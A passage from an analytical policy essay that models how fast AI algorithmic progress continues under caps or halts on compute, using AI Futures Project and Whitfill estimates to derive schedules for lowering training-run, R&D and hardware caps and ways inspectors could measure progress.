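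This does not mean that s drops to 0.3 on the first day. The laboratories keep all the compute they had, and at first they have lost nothing. But each further improvement is harder to find than the last, and normally the growth in effort makes up for that. Once effort grows more slowly, progress slows too, until the two are in balance again at 30% of the old rate. If progress is proportional to effort, the usual formula for research output gives

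s(t) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7e^(−0.143t)),

where t is the number of years since compute stopped growing. By this formula s is 0.76 after one year, 0.55 after three and 0.34 after twelve. Its average over the twelve years is 0.49, which agrees with the developer's own estimate of about half. The freeze also removes the growth in training compute, which by itself roughly halves the pace of capabilities. Together the two effects make progress towards the milestone about four times slower.

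A halt in 2029 causes a much smaller delay because the Automated Coder is then only 1.2 years away, too soon for the lost experiments to matter much. Developers would also have had two more years of growth in compute. The 2039 date therefore seems to depend heavily on when the Automated Coder would otherwise arrive. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project reported, and its August update made the group's forecasts slightly earlier. On those forecasts, a halt at the start of 2027 would come only about a year and a half before the milestone, so the smaller delay from the 2029 run may be the better guide.

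The AI Futures Project warns that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses. The model also leaves out any shift towards research that needs less compute. Such a shift would raise s.

Whitfill and colleagues use a simpler formula in which experiment compute is the only input to research. In the long run, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute, so s falls towards zero if that growth stops. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and no penalty for duplicated work, s(t) is roughly 1/(1 + t ln g). Efficiency still rises by about the same absolute amount each year, instead of the same percentage.

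Whitfill and colleagues mainly apply their formula to slower compute growth, not to a halt. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Adding research staff to the formula makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They checked one part of the theory on two families of models and found that the time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute. That check did not test whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the part that matters for s.

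The next table compares these paths with one in which the surviving share drops to 0.3 immediately. Experiment compute stays fixed in the second and third rows, g is 3, and governments lower only the limit on single training runs.

| Path of s | After one year | After five years | Where a 10^24 FLOP limit must stand after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0.3 at once | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
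| AI Futures figures | 0.76 | 0.46 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| Whitfill and colleagues' formula | 0.48 | 0.15 | 1.5 × 10^23 |

If a government accepted the AI Futures figures but planned around the long-run value of 0.3, its cap would be six times too high after five years.

### When each cut slows the research

All of this concerns a halt in compute growth. A falling cap on total R&D compute would also take away compute that developers already have for experiments, so it would affect research immediately.

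Suppose governments cut experiment compute tenfold and progress becomes 2.5 times slower, as the informal polling of researchers suggests. Then s is 0.4, and if g is 3, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3^0.4, or about 1.55, in the first year. Governments lower the cap by the same factor. If developers' experiment compute shrinks in proportion, research effort falls by a further factor of 1.55^0.4, or about 1.19, so s drops to 0.34 and the next cut needs to be only a factor of 1.45. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a cap that starts at current use.

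| Cut needed for year | Cap starts at current use | Cap starts at a tenth of current use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 times | 1.55 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times | 1.45 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.37 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 1.32 times |
| 5 | 1.4 times | 1.28 times |
| All five years | 23 times | 5.2 times |

The deep initial cut makes the later ones much gentler. Developers still don't end up with more compute, because a tenfold reduction followed by a 5.2-fold reduction is 52-fold in total. But the deep initial cut keeps AI capability lower and gives governments more time to react between cuts.

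The calculation holds research staff constant and ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. More staff, or AI systems doing research, would raise s, while the growing difficulty would lower it. The calculation also applies the polling figure to a series of further cuts, though that figure describes a single cut from today's level.

The feedback may not exist at all. If research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two versions, later cuts would not slow it, because each experiment would shrink along with the cap. If research depends on the total FLOP available for experiments, the cuts would slow it.

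### Ideas already in hand

When a cap begins, developers will have methods that they have tested but not yet used in a finished model, and other companies' published methods that they haven't adopted. They can apply this backlog without new discoveries. Developers need a training run to benefit from better software, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August 2026 to reflect this delay. A cap might shorten the delay, since smaller runs can finish sooner.

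Suppose the backlog is worth a year of normal progress, and developers use all of it in the first year before s settles at 0.3. With g at 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 9 × 10^22 after five years instead of 1.9 × 10^23. Nearly all of the extra cut falls in the first year, when a government that expected a large slowdown would be least prepared for it.

Governments could delay the backlog's effect with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists this option first, proposing it for American companies but considering its recommendations promising for international use too. The backlog would remain when the pause ended, and would be larger if experiments had continued during the pause.

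### Differences between the kinds of cap

Lowering a training-run cap takes no experiment compute away from developers, so it produces little of the feedback in the last table. Developers might make research 4% to 19% faster by moving compute from forbidden final runs to experiments. That would put s above 1, and if g is 3, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 3.1 to 3.7 a year. Scale-dependent innovations also lose some of their value under a cap, which lowers s, but Forethought's figure of about 0.5 for s depends almost entirely on the transformer. A government relying on a training-run cap alone would be rash to plan for annual cuts much smaller than g.

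An R&D compute cap gives more control over s, but keeping the cap constant would not hold capability constant. The simplest arrangement might be to fix the R&D cap well below current use and lower a separate training-run limit by a factor of g^s each year. Then s would follow a path like those for a halt in growth, but start lower.

If a hardware cap counts chips, and developers may replace old ones with models that are 1.3 times as fast each year, the cap must fall by a factor of 1.3 × g^s each year. With g at 3 and s at 0.5, that factor is about 2.25. Even if chips didn't improve, governments would have to make owners switch off 42% of their permitted chips every year, including chips that serve customers. Under a cap counted in FLOP, owners could move those chips to other work. A country is probably more likely to resist an order to switch off working machines than a lower limit on what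 its developers may train, so yearly cuts may suit a hardware cap least.

### The cost of a wrong schedule

Suppose governments plan for an s of 0.3, but research continues as before. If g is 3, they cut the training limit by a factor of 1.39 a year, and the best permitted model still improves each year as if its training compute had grown 2.2-fold. After five years it matches a model trained with 47 times the intended compute. That is about a year and a half of progress at today's pace, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. If g is 10, the best permitted model after five years matches one trained with more than 3,000 times the intended compute.

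The opposite mistake leaves the limit 47 times too low when g is 3. Developers can't train models that governments meant to allow, and inspectors have to look for much smaller runs than necessary. Governments can correct this by raising the limit. A limit that was too high is harder to correct, because the models trained under it already exist and people may have copied them. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, this is a reason to plan around a high s and relax the schedule once there is evidence of a slowdown.

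Calero points out that a cap also becomes harder to enforce as the gap widens between what the rules allow and what developers could achieve. Reaching the forbidden capability gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it, and each gains more by cheating. A high s widens the gap even when governments lower the cap on schedule.

Frequent reviews limit the error. If governments measure progress accurately every year and adjust the cap at once, the error in the first example never grows much beyond 2.2-fold. If they take two years to recognise the error, it reaches 4.7-fold.

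### Measuring what survives

To decide on the next cut, governments only need to know g^s, the yearly fall in the compute required for a fixed capability under the cap. Knowing g and s separately helps them judge whether the cap or the research limits are working, and predict what would happen if either changed.

Inspectors could measure the combined rate directly. They would choose a reference model when the cap began, then every six months find the smallest training run that could match it using the best methods then available. After the first six months, that run would need 58% of the original compute if progress continued at threefold a year, 76% if s were 0.5, and 85% if s were 0.3. The test would need questions that developers had never seen, and a rule on whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models. Mandatory reporting of training compute would make the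 results more reliable than today's estimates.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare leading models across many benchmarks, offers a second check. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put growth on the index at 15 points a year. The project assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, a tenfold increase is worth about 14 points. Models trained at a fixed limit would then gain 6.6 points a year if s were 1, 3.3 if it were 0.5 and 2 if it were 0.3.

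However, the conversion is sensitive to g. If g is 10, a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 9 points, so a gain of 4 points at fixed compute would mean efficiency had improved 2.7-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Inspectors could determine g by having a developer train the same design at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and comparing the scores.

If developers hid their best methods, all these results would be too low, so governments would also want to monitor what goes into research. Calero suggests counting the FLOP of every research activity, including failed runs, and checking the total against all the compute a company owns minus what it uses for inference. A dishonest company could still label research as inference. Regulators could also ask when the discoveries behind each new model were made. If most of the second year's gains came from ideas older than the cap, progress would probably slow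 once developers had used up those ideas.

Another warning sign would be if AI kept speeding up the developers' own programmers by a growing factor. Kokotajlo's median estimate in August was a factor of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, a pace that would take the factor past 6 within a year. If a cap held capability in place, the factor should level off, apart from gains from learning to use existing models better. If it kept rising, AI labour might be starting to replace the missing compute.

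The first year's results would be the hardest to interpret. With g at 3 and experiment compute frozen at its current level, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall 3-fold that year if the freeze had no effect on research, 2.6-fold on the AI Futures figures, and 2.1-fold on Whitfill and colleagues' formula. By the third year, the yearly falls would be 3-fold, 1.9-fold and 1.3-fold, which inspectors could tell apart much more easily.
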